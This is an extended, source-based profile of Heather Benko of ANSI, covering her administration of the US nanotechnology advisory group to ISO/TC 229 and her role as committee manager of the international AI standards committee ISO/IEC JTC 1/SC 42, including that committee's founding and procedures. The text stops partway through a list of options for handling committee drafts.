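# Heather Benko: her career at ANSI and her work as committee manager of the international AI standards committee

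## Who is Heather Benko, and what kind of organisation does she work for?

Heather Benko is a technical standards administrator at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private non-profit body that represents the United States in international standards work. She has two posts on record. In nanotechnology, the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, she administers the American group that takes part in an international committee. In artificial intelligence (AI), she has been committee manager of SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, since it was founded in 2017. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, mentions her appointment in its account of how SC 42 began, and the committee's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) contains the same statement.

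Both posts are administrative. People in Benko's position run the groups in which experts from companies, government agencies, universities and other organisations write the standards. Most of the public evidence about her consists of her name and a title at the foot of a news item or the head of a committee document.

### Voluntary consensus standards

A technical standard is a written specification that many parties agree to use. It might set the dimensions of a screw thread, the steps of a laboratory test or the meaning of a term. In *Nanotechnology Standardization Activities*, slides for ANSI, Benko (2010) defined standards as "market-driven" specifications for products and services, and regulations as mandatory ones. A manufacturer may ignore a standard, at the risk of losing customers, but must follow a regulation. A regulator may also write a voluntary standard into law, which makes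 it binding on everyone the law covers. Benko also explained conformity assessment, the testing or certification used to check a product against a standard or regulation.

Benko cited an estimate that standards and the regulations that embody them affect roughly 80 per cent of world trade in goods. The estimate comes from testimony by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to the House of Representatives in September 2000. It counts voluntary standards and mandatory regulations together, so the share affected by voluntary standards alone is unknown.

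"Consensus" means that a standard comes about through general agreement, after a serious attempt to resolve objections. The agreement need not be unanimous. In a webinar for standards developers, ANSI (2024) explained how its own rules for American standards are meant to achieve this. The group that decides on a text should have a balance of interests. If the makers of a product outnumber its users, for instance, the developer has to approach users specifically, and ANSI's reviewers expect evidence that it did. The public can comment on a proposed standard, and objectors can appeal.

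Some standards are not written for a particular product. ANSI's *U.S. Contributes to Nanotechnology Standards Efforts for the Greater Good* (2021) is about one of these, a 13-part international vocabulary for nanotechnology. The vocabulary defines terms, including those for carbon nano-objects, so that laboratories and firms in different countries use the same word for the same material.

### ISO, IEC and their joint committee

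The vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. Their members are national bodies, each of which represents a country and casts its vote. Examples are the British Standards Institution (BSI) for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany, SAC for China and ANSI for the United States. Benko's 2010 slides listed about a hundred national bodies in ISO, which by then had published more than 15,000 standards since 1947.

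ISO and the IEC work through technical committees, each with a number and a subject. For example, ISO/TC 229, established in 2005, is the ISO committee for nanotechnologies. Information technology concerned both organisations, so in 1987 they founded a joint committee for it, JTC 1. This committee has subcommittees, and number 42 covers AI. Its full designation, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, therefore lists the two parent organisations, their joint committee and the subcommittee.

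JTC 1 has 22 subcommittees, more than 3,200 published standards and more than 4,500 experts, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*. Thirty-five national bodies are P-members, which participate and vote, and another 65 are O-members, which only observe.

### What ANSI does

ANSI describes itself as a private, non-profit membership organisation. It is not a government agency, though its name suggests one. Five engineering societies and three government agencies founded it in 1918, and its members include companies, government bodies and other organisations.

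ANSI is the American member of ISO and, through its US National Committee, of the IEC. Within the United States, it supervises a system in which other organisations, rather than ANSI itself, write the standards. It does not certify products, services or people, and it forbids manufacturers to use its name in a compliance mark on a product, because buyers would take the mark for ANSI's approval.

ANSI described the stages of the domestic system in the 2024 webinar. An organisation that wants to produce American National Standards first submits its procedures. ANSI's Executive Standards Council accredits the organisation if the procedures comply with the Essential Requirements, the institute's rules on due process. The developer can then draft a standard, open it to public review and send evidence of consensus to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, which decides whether the text may carry the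 title "American National Standard". Standards come up for maintenance every five years, and approval expires automatically after ten years if nobody has revised or reaffirmed the text. ANSI also audits the developers, typically every five years. A few developers, the "audited designators", may give their own standards the title without the board's review, but they undergo additional audits. At the start of 2024 there were 234 accredited developers and some 14,000 American National Standards.

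In the same webinar slides, ANSI listed Benko among seven people in Procedures and Standards Administration, the New York department that answers developers' questions about these rules. There is no record of what she did for that department. Her 2010 slides also place her in the New York office, where ANSI runs its programmes for domestic coordination and international standards.

### Secretariat and Technical Advisory Group

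ANSI's international work puts its staff in two quite different positions, and Benko occupies both.

An international committee's secretariat is the national body that agrees to run its administration for every country on the committee. The person who does this work is the committee manager, though older documents and some current ANSI pages use the word "secretary".

A Technical Advisory Group (TAG) is the American group that decides the country's position on the work of a single international committee. According to the page of ANSI's nanotechnology panel, the TAG also supplies the delegates who represent the United States at the committee's meetings. In a June 2008 article for the website Technology Law Source, ANSI wrote that members review documents and position statements from other countries, mostly by correspondence, and work out an American response, and that each member has an equal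 voice whatever the size of its organisation. The nanotechnology TAG had over 55 members in 2010, according to Benko's slides. It also chose the American experts for the committee's working groups and could propose new standards.

The administrator of a TAG does not decide these positions. ANSI's *U.S. TAG to ISO/TC 229, Nanotechnologies* gives the full TAG the final decision on all American positions and ballots, and its working groups only advise it. In *Nanotechnology Standardization Activities*, a final report on an award, Benko (2017) describes ANSI's part as administrative support and expertise on international procedures.

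In nanotechnology, the British body BSI is the secretariat of the international committee, while ANSI runs the American TAG and Benko works for the American side. In AI, ANSI is the secretariat of the international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, according to ISO. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) also lists ANSI and Benko together at the top. INCITS, a US committee for information-technology standards, runs the American TAG for SC 42, as ANSI (2024) noted in its account of a listening session on AI standards. INCITS's group therefore decides the American vote on an AI standard, and nothing in Benko's post gives her a part in that decision.

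It is also fairly unusual for ANSI's own staff to do this work in JTC 1. The United States holds the secretariats of JTC 1 and seven of its subcommittees, but ANSI directly administers only two of those seven, the ones for biometrics and for AI. Bill Ash of INCITS is secretary of four others.

### Education and titles

The only source for Benko's education is *Heather Benko*, an undated profile on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). She has a BA from Denison University in Ohio and a master's degree in theological studies (MTS) from Vanderbilt University's Divinity School in Tennessee. The profile doesn't list dates for the degrees or a subject for the BA. It also lists her in ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts, under the heading "Intergovernmental". That label is odd because she works for a private institute, and her committee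 answers to ISO and the IEC, whose members are standards bodies rather than states.

Her career at ANSI is easier to follow, though only through the titles given with her name. In the 2008 article, ANSI listed her without a job title as the contact for joining its nanotechnology panel or the TAG. By September 2012, when ANSI (2012) announced new chairs for the panel, she was senior manager for nanotechnology standardization activities. ANSI gave her the same title in a June 2015 news item on the committee's first decade and in *With Standards, the Potential of Nanotechnology Keeps Growing* (2021), dated 8 October, so she spent at least nine years at that rank.

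Other titles from the same years describe her functions. Occupational Health & Safety's *New Chair Approved for Nanotechnology Advisory Panel* (2017) calls her "TAG administrator", and Wael William Diab (2019), the chair of SC 42, listed her as the committee's secretary in a January presentation. Neither title marks a change of rank, since she was a senior manager before and after both.

| Date | Title or function | Source |
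|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Contact for the nanotechnology panel and the TAG; no job title | ANSI, article for Technology Law Source |
| September 2012 | Senior manager, nanotechnology standardization activities | ANSI, announcement of panel chairs |
| June 2015 | Senior manager, nanotechnology standardization activities | ANSI, news item |
| June 2015 to August 2016 | Principal investigator on an award supporting US representation in ISO/TC 229 | Benko, final report |
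| January 2017 | TAG administrator, ISO/TC 229 | Occupational Health & Safety |
| January 2019 | Secretary, SC 42 | Diab, presentation |
| April 2021 | Senior manager, nanotechnology standardization activities | ANSI, news item |
| October 2021 | Senior manager, nanotechnology standardization activities | ANSI, interview article |
| October 2024 | Committee manager, SC 42 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, plenary resolutions |
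| July 2025 (stored copy) | Associate director, nanotechnology standardization activities | ANSI, TAG page |
| August 2026 (stored copy) | Associate director, nanotechnology standardization activities | ANSI, panel page |
| Undated | Associate director; secretary, SC 42 | ANSI, JTC 1 page |

The OECD.AI profile, which lists her as a senior manager, conflicts with the last three entries. ANSI's pages deserve more weight because ANSI is her employer and three of its pages give her title as associate director. The profile most likely predates her promotion, which came between October 2021 and July 2025. Her new title still includes "nanotechnology", so she seems to have taken on the SC 42 work in addition to her earlier post. The year she joined ANSI, any earlier employer and the exact date of her promotion remain unknown.

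## What did she do in nanotechnology standards?

Benko administers the US Technical Advisory Group (TAG) to ISO/TC 229, the ISO committee for nanotechnology. She is also the contact for ANSI's Nanotechnology Standards Panel, which coordinates standards work among American organisations. Documents from 2008 to 2026 list her in one role or the other, but few describe her daily work. The best evidence of that work is in ANSI's rules for TAG administrators and her 2017 final report on a US Department of Energy award.

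### The Nanotechnology Standards Panel

The panel is slightly older than the international committee. On 15 June 2004, John Marburger, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote to ask whether ANSI would consider coordinating nanotechnology standards, including nomenclature. He wanted a set of names that industry, investors, government agencies and universities could all use, according to ANSI's *No Small Feat* (2019). Benko quoted the letter in her 2010 slides. ANSI set up the panel in August 2004, and OSTP credited its own request in a notice titled *OSTP initiates ANSI Establishment of Nanotechnology Standards Panel*.

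The panel's steering committee first met on 28 September 2004 in Gaithersburg, Maryland, with co-chairs from government, industry and academia. The panel made about 40 recommendations on terminology, measurement, test methods, health and safety, and quality control in manufacturing. BSI, the British standards body, then proposed that ISO create a nanotechnology committee, which became ISO/TC 229 in 2005. ANSI counts that proposal as an outcome of the panel's first meeting. Nothing on record connects Benko with these events, and the earliest document that names her in the field dates from June 2008.

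The panel's members work out which standards exist and where one is missing. The panel does not write standards itself, so it then looks for a standards organisation willing to write the missing one. It had nearly 70 members in 2010. In 2013 it opened a public database, which held more than 154 published standards by 2019, and in 2015 it started a newsletter. In 2017 and 2018 it held meetings on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, to ask companies and specialists whether existing standards met their needs.

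Benko appears in the records of this work as a point of contact. ANSI tells organisations that want to join the panel to contact her, and in 2019 it told readers who wanted the newsletter to do the same. No document confirms that she organised the meetings or edited the newsletter, though she may well have.

### How the TAG forms an American position

In her slides, Benko called the TAG a "mirror image" of the international committee, ISO/TC 229. The TAG has an American counterpart for each of the committee's working groups. The committee had four groups in 2010, for terminology, measurement, health and safety, and materials specifications. ISO has since added a fifth, for products and applications.

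A new standard begins as a proposal and passes through a working draft, a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft before ISO publishes it. If the subject is not yet mature, ISO may stop at the committee draft and publish a report or specification instead. American members can comment or vote along the way through the TAG. *International Standardization in Nanotechnology* (2012), a set of ANSI recruitment slides, explained this to prospective members and listed Benko as the contact.

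Under ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025), a position on a technical text needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions. If the vote is at a meeting, a majority of the voting members must be present. Members who vote against the text must give reasons, and the TAG must then try to resolve their objections and tell them the result. These are model rules, and a TAG may use its own version with ANSI's approval, so the nanotechnology group's thresholds could differ.

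The same rules define a TAG administrator as an organisation, in this case ANSI. Benko does the job on ANSI's behalf, and in practice the title has passed to her: ANSI's *Update on ISO TC 229's Prodigious Activity in Nanotechnology Standardization* (2015) calls her "the TAG administrator". The administrator's duties include:

- arranging meetings, distributing documents and keeping minutes and ballot results
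- maintaining the membership list and checking that members take part
- sending approved positions and lists of delegates to ANSI, which passes the positions on to ISO
- setting up a procedure for appeals
- reporting to ANSI each year on the group's activity and its compliance with the rules.

Under the model rules, the administrator decides who may join, taking the balance of interests into account, and can remove members who stop attending or voting. It also appoints the chair, subject to a majority vote of the members. As administrator, ANSI appointed Ajit Jillavenkatesa of NIST as chair in 2016, and the TAG approved the choice on 21 September. How much of this work ANSI delegates to Benko is unknown.

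### The Edmonton meeting

Benko's report to the Department of Energy covers 2 June 2015 to 14 August 2016 and describes a full round of the TAG's work. She was the principal investigator, the person responsible for the award.

The round began in August 2015 with meetings of the TAG's working groups. The full TAG then settled the American positions for the ISO/TC 229 meetings in Edmonton, Canada. Some positions were for ballot resolution meetings, where national delegations work through the comments submitted with the votes on a draft. Others concerned the development of particular documents. The TAG also took positions on five projects of CEN/TC 352, the European nanotechnology committee. These were candidates for joint development under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and the European standards organisation CEN share work.

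Twenty-three American delegates took the positions to Edmonton, where the committee met from 28 September to 2 October. They attended all four working groups, the task groups on sustainability and on consumer and societal questions, and the closing plenary. Benko offered sample positions on request but included none in her report. She also did not record what the delegates achieved, so the report is good evidence of how the TAG prepared but not of how much influence it had.

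In April 2016 the TAG met again to review the action items from Edmonton and prepare for smaller working-group meetings in May. Twelve American experts went to the meeting in Lowell, Massachusetts, and four went to the one in Kyoto.

During the award, the United States also proposed two new technical reports for the working group on health, safety and environment. One was about strategies for measuring manufactured nanomaterials in the environment, and the other was about in vitro studies of airborne nanomaterials, which use cells or tissue outside a living body. Technical reports give information and do not set requirements.

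The first proposal seems to have led to ISO TR 21386, a 26-page report on measuring nano-objects in environmental samples. Their titles differ, but the subject, working group and lead country match. ANSI announced the report's publication in 2019, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *ISO Technical Report Helps Assess Nanomaterials' Environmental Impacts* (2019). A document of this kind therefore took about three years or more from proposal to publication. The second proposal had passed its first international ballot by August 2016, and its project group was due to hold an opening meeting in Singapore.

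A list of the committee's projects at that date is attached to Benko's report. The health and safety group had 12, of which the United States led six and shared the lead on a seventh. Across the committee, ten projects are marked "US Experts Needed", including three that the United States was leading. The TAG evidently had continuing trouble finding volunteers.

### Members and money

The TAG had more than 50 members at the time, and their fees paid for much of the programme. The Food and Drug Administration, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), NIST and the State Department were among those paying. The Department of Agriculture contributed a grant. Benko did not give amounts for any of these, or for the Energy Department's award.

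ANSI's current rules help explain this arrangement. ANSI prefers an outside organisation to administer a TAG wherever that is reasonably possible. It administers one itself only if interested parties promise in writing to cover its costs for at least three years and one of three other conditions is met: the affected industry asks it to, no eligible outside organisation exists, or circumstances otherwise require it. There is no record of which of these three conditions applied to nanotechnology.

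Membership is open to any American party with a material interest in the subject, but that does not guarantee a broad group. After ISO/TC 229's seventh meeting, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, wrote in its *Shanghai diary* that government and industry interests dominated ISO's national delegations. EDF was writing about ISO as a whole, but the American TAG's officers fit the description fairly well. Of the five working-group chairs on ANSI's list, two come from NIST, two represent the American Chemistry Council (an industry association), and one works for Intertox, a private company. Officers are a small part of the membership, however, and ANSI's 2012 slides also mention universities and "general interest" members, without giving the number of each.

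### Support for an international working group

One activity in the Energy Department report was international. ISO/TC 229's members had assigned leadership of the health, safety and environment working group to the United States, and ANSI gave the group "secretariat and procedural support". The same fees and grant paid for this support.

Vladimir Murashov of NIOSH was the group's convenor, or leader. ANSI's *U.S. Leadership of International Nanotechnology Standards* (2014) reported that the international committee had chosen him unanimously. He led the technical work, and ANSI handled administration and procedure.

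Before 2017, Benko's programme served both a national delegation and an international group. ANSI's stated aim for the TAG was to get American positions into the committee's programme of work. In the working group, ANSI assisted experts from many countries, which calls for neutrality between them. Benko did not identify the staff who supported the working group, so it is unclear how much of that work she did herself. A working group is also a smaller body than a committee, and BSI remained the secretariat of ISO/TC 229 as a whole.

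### The 2010 slides

Benko's 2010 presentation contains the most complete argument for standards under her name. It opens with the 80 per cent trade estimate and her definitions of standards, regulations and conformity assessment, then turns to nanotechnology.

Benko argued that the field needs standards partly because they encourage companies to develop and sell new technologies and make it easier for new firms to enter a market. Standards also improve communication. For example, a buyer and a supplier who use the same definition of a carbon nanotube can write a contract without first arguing about the term. Benko added that standards protect public health and the environment, help innovations spread, and form part of the basis for regulation.

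A voluntary standard can later become part of a regulation, so companies have a reason to take part in standards work before any regulation exists. The TAG used this argument to recruit members in 2012.

The slides list each of these benefits in a few words and give no evidence from nanotechnology. The presentation also doesn't mention the drawbacks of standards, such as the cost of taking part or the risk of standardizing a method too early.

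Benko presented this case as an ANSI employee, and her personal opinion of it is not on record, so it is safest to read the case as ANSI's message. Every slide carries ANSI's copyright line, and one states its mission, which includes making American business more competitive. The 2012 recruitment slides, which do not name a speaker, give several of the same reasons.

### Recent work

ISO/TC 229 has grown since 2010, when it had 35 participating members and 10 observers. By its twentieth anniversary, it had 39 participating members and 18 observers, with 114 published standards and 40 projects under way, according to ANSI's *Building the Nano Standards Frontier* (2025). The United States had led the development of 29 of the published standards, about a quarter, and it still leads the health and safety group.

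Attendance at the committee's meetings is low relative to its membership. Only 20 participating members attended the November 2025 plenary in Incheon, South Korea, five more than the year before, according to the Japanese research institute AIST's *Nanotechnology Newsletter, No.28* (2026).

In the anniversary article, ANSI quoted three former chairs of the American TAG on the committee's achievements. It mentioned Benko only at the end, as the person to contact about joining. The TAG had four chairs between 2005 and 2025: Clayton Teague, Steven Brown, Jillavenkatesa and Murashov. Documents show Benko in the nanotechnology programme under all four, so she has been there longer than any of them served as chair.

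She was still arranging the TAG's meetings in 2026. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a US government agency, publishes a calendar of meetings that its staff attend. According to its entry *U.S. Technical Advisory Group WG3 to ISO/TC 229 Nanotechnologies* (2026), Benko requested an online meeting, scheduled for 14 April, at which the TAG's health and safety group was to discuss projects for the next international session. The international committee met in Sydney in May, and the TAG scheduled a review of the results for 13 July, according to CPSC's *US TAG to ISO/TC 229 (Nanotechnologies) meeting* (2026).

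## How did she become committee manager of SC 42?

ANSI most probably appointed Benko after JTC 1 gave the United States the secretariat of SC 42 in October 2017. This is an inference from ISO and IEC rules, because no known document records who chose her or why. The committee's founding is much better documented, including how the post became ANSI's to fill.

### The Vladivostok plenary

JTC 1 created SC 42 at its annual plenary in Vladivostok, Russia, on 2–6 October 2017. More than 80 experts from 18 countries attended, and AI came up in many of the reports and presentations, according to a press text by ISO/IEC JTC 1. JTC 1 had already published AI vocabularies, the first in 1995. More recently, its group on emerging technology had done an initial study of AI, covering national strategies, industry collaborations and open-source projects.

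The plenary's decision is known as Resolution 12. IEC (2017) attached the text to a paper for its management board. In the resolution, JTC 1:

- established SC 42 as the focus of its own AI work and as a source of guidance for other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications
- gave the secretariat to the national body of the United States
- named Wael Diab as chair
- recorded China's offer to host the first meeting
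- noted that China was interested in a vice-chair post.

All 18 national bodies listed on the application form approved the resolution, including China and the United States. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 attendance record also includes Indonesia and the Netherlands, which the form does not list. The form describes the decision as unanimous, so these two may have attended as observers or abstained.

China hoped to get the vice-chair post through "twinning", an ISO arrangement in which two national bodies share a leadership role. It does not seem to have succeeded, since the list of present and past SC 42 officers in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) includes no vice-chair.

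JTC 1 also recommended that the new committee work on foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. In a separate decision, Resolution 13, it transferred its existing work on Big Data to SC 42. The societal concerns topic and the Big Data work both later caused difficulty at ISO.

### The reasons for a new committee

Lisa Rajchel, who ran JTC 1's secretariat for ANSI, signed the application form on 19 October. The form contains JTC 1's reasons for wanting a committee on AI.

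JTC 1 argued first that AI had become commercially important. Large amounts of data and computing power were now available, more products and services used AI effectively, and organisations new to the field wanted standards. Governments and regulators had also begun to take an interest. Because new regulation was possible, JTC 1 thought it was the right time to start.

Another reason was that people needed standards to discuss AI in shared terms. JTC 1 also expected that society would not widely accept or use AI without new standards. It knew of no work elsewhere that would overlap with the committee's.

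JTC 1 made these arguments as an applicant, and it offered little evidence for the last one. Applicants were also asked to consider the extra resources a secretariat would need, but JTC 1 did not mention resources in its answer, so the form does not show how much staff time ANSI expected the work to take.

### Ratification by ISO and the IEC

Under the Directives, the joint rules for technical work published by ISO/IEC (2017), a committee can establish a subcommittee if a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting approves, at least five members intend to take part actively, and a national body is ready to run the secretariat. The management boards of ISO and the IEC must then ratify the decision, so JTC 1 could not found SC 42 alone.

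The IEC circulated its paper on 20 October and asked its board to vote by 17 November on whether to ratify the new subcommittee "with allocation of the secretariat to ANSI (USA)". The board agreed.

ISO's board was more hesitant and ratified SC 42 on 22 November on the condition that the initial programme exclude both societal concerns and the Big Data work. ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2017* (2017) records that some board members had raised concerns about the programme, but it does not identify them or explain their objections. The board attached no condition to the choice of secretariat.

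### The evidence for Benko's appointment

Resolution 12 names the country that would run the secretariat and the person who would chair the committee, but not Benko. The application form does not name her either; it has a space for the national body holding the secretariat but none for the individual who would do the work. ISO's resolution of 22 November also does not mention her.

The earliest known document that names her in the post is an ANSI notice seeking American experts for the new committee, which JTC 1's list of press coverage dates to 16 January 2018. ANSI called Benko "SC 42 secretary" and directed questions about the committee to her. She therefore had the post within about three months of the plenary.

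JTC 1 described the appointment only in later histories. In one, it wrote that Benko "was appointed as the Committee Manager", without giving a date or saying who appointed her. The sentence comes shortly after an account of the management boards' deliberations in November 2017, so a reader might conclude that the boards appointed her. In ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the same sentence follows a description of Resolution 12 and Diab's appointment, which suggests that the plenary chose her, but the documents from 2017 support neither reading.

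The Directives provide a better explanation. The edition in force in 2017 required the national body holding the secretariat to "appoint a qualified individual as secretary". ANSI held the secretariat, so it had the right to make the appointment, and the other countries had no vote.

For a chair, by contrast, the secretariat nominates a candidate, and the parent committee must approve the nomination by a two-thirds majority. This probably explains why JTC 1 named Diab but not Benko in its resolution.

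This inference is not certain, because JTC 1 had its own supplement to the Directives in 2017, which may have changed the rule on secretaries. The current edition of the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), which replaced the JTC 1 supplement, keeps the rule but now uses the wording "Secretary/Committee Manager". The IEC uses the title "Secretary", and ISO, which administers SC 42, uses "Committee Manager".

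No source shows why ANSI chose Benko, whether it considered anyone else, or whether she asked for the job. Her experience in ANSI's nanotechnology programme would be useful in running an international committee, but no document connects it with the appointment. None of the earlier documents that name her is about AI.

### The first meeting in Beijing

SC 42 accepted China's offer and held its first meeting in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018. Seventeen countries sent 87 delegates, 15 as participating members and two as observing members. These figures come from Natalia Cassagnes's presentation in *Standardization Opportunities in Luxembourg* (2018), a set of slides from ILNAS, Luxembourg's national standards body. The delegates came from large and small companies, research organisations and standards bodies.

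The committee adopted 13 resolutions. The first two dealt with the conditions that ISO's board had set in November.

In the first, SC 42 asked for the Big Data work despite the board's objection and instructed its secretary to submit the request to JTC 1 by 30 April. The resolution does not name Benko, but she held the post, so this is one of her earliest recorded tasks. JTC 1's secretary consulted the secretary of ISO's board and transferred the work on 7 May. JTC 1 then disbanded the working group that had been responsible for it.

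The second resolution was about societal concerns. SC 42 acknowledged that the term was very broad and included some matters outside JTC 1's field, but argued that JTC 1 already worked on comparable subjects, such as privacy protection, accessibility and measures of sustainability for data centres. It suggested algorithmic bias, human safety in the design of AI algorithms, and eavesdropping by AI systems as possible topics for its own work. It asked JTC 1 to forward its request to ISO's board, which would have to lift the exclusion.

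On 28 May, ISO's board agreed to include "certain aspects" of societal concerns, according to ISO (2018), but it did not specify which ones. Cassagnes's slides, dated the following day, still describe the decision as pending. The IEC did not need to vote again because its original approval had covered societal concerns.

The delegates also set up the committee's first structure, with one working group and three study groups. The working group, led by Paul Cotton of Canada, took on foundational standards and received two projects, one on AI concepts and terminology and one on a framework for systems that use machine learning. The study groups, with leaders from China, Ireland, and Japan, were to examine computational approaches, trustworthiness, and use cases. They would report to the second plenary and could propose new standards.

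### Founded in 2017 or 2018?

Sources disagree on the year SC 42 began because it was set up in stages. JTC 1 adopted its resolution in October 2017, and the management boards ratified it in November, though ISO's board did so conditionally. The process ended in May 2018, when ISO approved the revised programme.

ISO gives 2017 as the committee's creation date on its committee page, and ILNAS specifies November of that year. ISO's magazine, ISOfocus, dates the committee to 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1 mentions the October resolution in its business plan but treats May 2018 as the end of the "ratification and establishment" process.

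JTC 1 gave ANSI the secretariat of SC 42 in 2017. The exact date of Benko's appointment as committee manager is unclear. JTC 1's history implies late 2017, and the ANSI notice confirms only that she was in the post by mid-January 2018.

### How observers saw the arrangement

Within two months of the Beijing meeting, Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) reported in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, an article for the think tank New America, that the secretariat had been "hotly contested" before it went to ANSI. They cited unnamed people familiar with the process. They described the choice of Beijing for the first meeting, and of Diab as chair, as "a consolation of sorts" to China. Diab was then a senior director at the Chinese technology company Huawei.

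They thought the secretariat was worth competing for because international standards bodies often lack the staff and expertise to manage everything themselves, which gives a secretariat "an important guiding role". But they were more concerned about China's influence. China had sent a large delegation of officials, academics and companies, including Huawei and Tencent, and one of its officials led a study group. They argued that if the committee took up ethical and social questions, Chinese participants could help set international norms on them, and independent civil society groups might have less of a say.

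The official documents fit part of this account. Resolution 12 covers the American secretariat, Diab's appointment and China's offer to host, so JTC 1 did settle the three matters together. The resolution does not describe them as a bargain.

There is less evidence of a formal contest over the secretariat. Under the Directives, if two or more national bodies offer to run the same subcommittee, the management board chooses between them. In March 2018, for example, ISO's board thanked France, Germany and Russia for their offers to run a subcommittee on reactor technology, and chose Germany. Its resolution on SC 42 mentions no rival offer. If there was a contest, the countries involved probably settled it informally before JTC 1 voted.

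Diab's appointment can also be interpreted in more than one way. His employer was Chinese, but JTC 1 lists him under the United States, and under the rules the secretariat, in this case the American one, nominates the chair. The Directives require both the chair and the secretariat to act internationally and set aside any national position. This limits what either country could properly gain from the posts, though it cannot guarantee that the people in them will comply.

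ANSI had disclosed Diab's job in its January notice. No reply to the article from ANSI, JTC 1 or Diab is on record. Ding and colleagues did not mention Benko, and they described a contest between countries rather than between candidates for her post.

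## What does the committee manager of SC 42 do, and what is on record of her work there?

The committee manager prepares SC 42's meetings, circulates its documents, runs many of its ballots and advises its members on procedure. Benko must do this equally for all member countries, although an American organisation employs her. These duties come from the rules for the post, and the documents that name her contain very little about how she carries them out.

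The rules are in the Directives. ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its committees that the current edition would apply from 5 October 2026. Benko has therefore done most of her work under earlier editions, which may have set some different deadlines.

### Meetings, projects and members

Under ISO/IEC rules, ANSI remains responsible for the whole secretariat and may appoint assistants to share the committee manager's work. SC 42's published officer lists include no assistant.

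SC 42 holds two plenaries a year. The committee manager must send out the notice and a draft agenda at least 16 weeks before a face-to-face plenary, or at least eight weeks before a virtual one. The manager writes up the resolutions so that delegates can confirm them during the meeting, then posts them within 48 hours of the close. The minutes follow within four weeks. Only the committee manager may record a plenary, and only if no participant objects. The manager must keep the recording confidential and destroy it once the members have approved the minutes.

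Between plenaries, the secretariat tracks the committee's projects. If a project does not reach the final approval stage within 36 months, ISO's central office in Geneva cancels it. The committee manager can ask for one extension of up to 12 months for an international standard. The secretariat is also supposed to suggest dropping projects that are far behind schedule or short of support, and to keep JTC 1 informed of the committee's activities.

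The secretariat also has to report any P-member that misses two meetings in a row and has no experts in the technical work, or that fails to vote in certain ballots. ISO can then downgrade that member to an O-member. When a working group convenor's term ends, the committee manager looks for candidates and gives countries at least six weeks to suggest someone.

The job does not require expertise in AI, which helps explain how Benko, whose earlier record is entirely in nanotechnology, could run the administration of an AI committee. Under the Directives, a committee manager needs to know the rules, organise well and have training for technical and administrative work. The secretariat must give the manager access to experts for technical questions. A chair, by contrast, should be "fully knowledgeable of the subject".

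### Neutrality and influence

A secretariat must act "in a purely international capacity", so Benko should handle an American comment on a draft exactly as she would a Chinese or German one. The rule matters particularly for ANSI because it runs SC 42's secretariat and is also the American member of ISO.

A country that is a P-member of SC 42 can appeal to JTC 1 within eight weeks of a decision that it thinks breaks the Directives. If the secretariat persistently fails in its duties, JTC 1's P-members can vote by majority to give the role to another country.

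The committee manager still has some influence. After members comment on a draft, the manager recommends what should happen to it next, and the chair consults the manager when judging whether members agree. The secretariat may also propose new standards. These powers somewhat support Ding and colleagues' view that a secretariat can guide a committee's work, but they are fairly limited because the members vote on new projects and finished standards, and the committee manager has no vote.

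### The chair and the American group

The chair, Wael William Diab, leads the meetings and is responsible for the committee's overall management. He decides whether the members have reached consensus and whether a draft is ready for an international vote. He also guides the committee manager in her duties, although the Directives make the chair and the secretariat jointly responsible for running the committee effectively. Neither he nor the committee manager has a vote.

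A chair can serve at most nine years, and ISO lists Diab's term as ending in 2027. The Directives set no such limit for committee managers. If Benko stays in the post, she will work with his successor, whom ANSI has the right to nominate.

The two of them can now also propose vice-chairs, whom the P-members must approve by a two-thirds majority. SC 42 still had none when JTC 1 published its 2025 list of officers.

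The US Technical Advisory Group for SC 42 has its own officers. INCITS's *AI*, an undated committee page, lists Rohit Israni of CertientAI as chair, Lenora Zimmerman of Google as vice-chair, Michael Thieme of Accenture as secretary, and John Calhoon of Microsoft as international representative. Benko is not among them. Thieme's title is easy to confuse with the older name for Benko's post, but Thieme serves the American group, while Benko serves the international committee.

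### An example: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The standard's history shows when a committee manager is involved. The duties described below come from the current Directives, although SC 42 wrote the standard under earlier editions. No document shows which of these duties Benko carried out herself.

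According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the work began at the Tokyo plenary in October 2019, when SC 42 set up an advisory group on a possible management system standard. At its April 2020 plenary, the committee approved a justification study, which ISO and the IEC require before work starts on any such standard, mainly to establish that there is a market for it. At both plenaries, the committee manager's task was to prepare the agenda and documents and to record the decisions.

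A new project also needs a ballot, which normally lasts 12 weeks. The chair and the secretariat first check that the proposal contains enough information for countries to vote on it. It needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts. A country that votes against the proposal has to give a reason, or its vote does not count, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good. If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the committee manager can hold a further four-week ballot to find more.

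SC 42 probably held this ballot between April and October 2020. At the October plenary, it approved a plan for the project and assigned it to Working Group 1, which is responsible for foundational standards.

The working group's experts then wrote the text. Once they have a committee draft, the secretariat sends it to all members for at least eight weeks. It has another four weeks to compile the comments, and the committee manager adds a recommendation, after consulting the chair and the project leader. There are three options:

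- to discuss the draft at a meeting
- to revise it and ask for comments again
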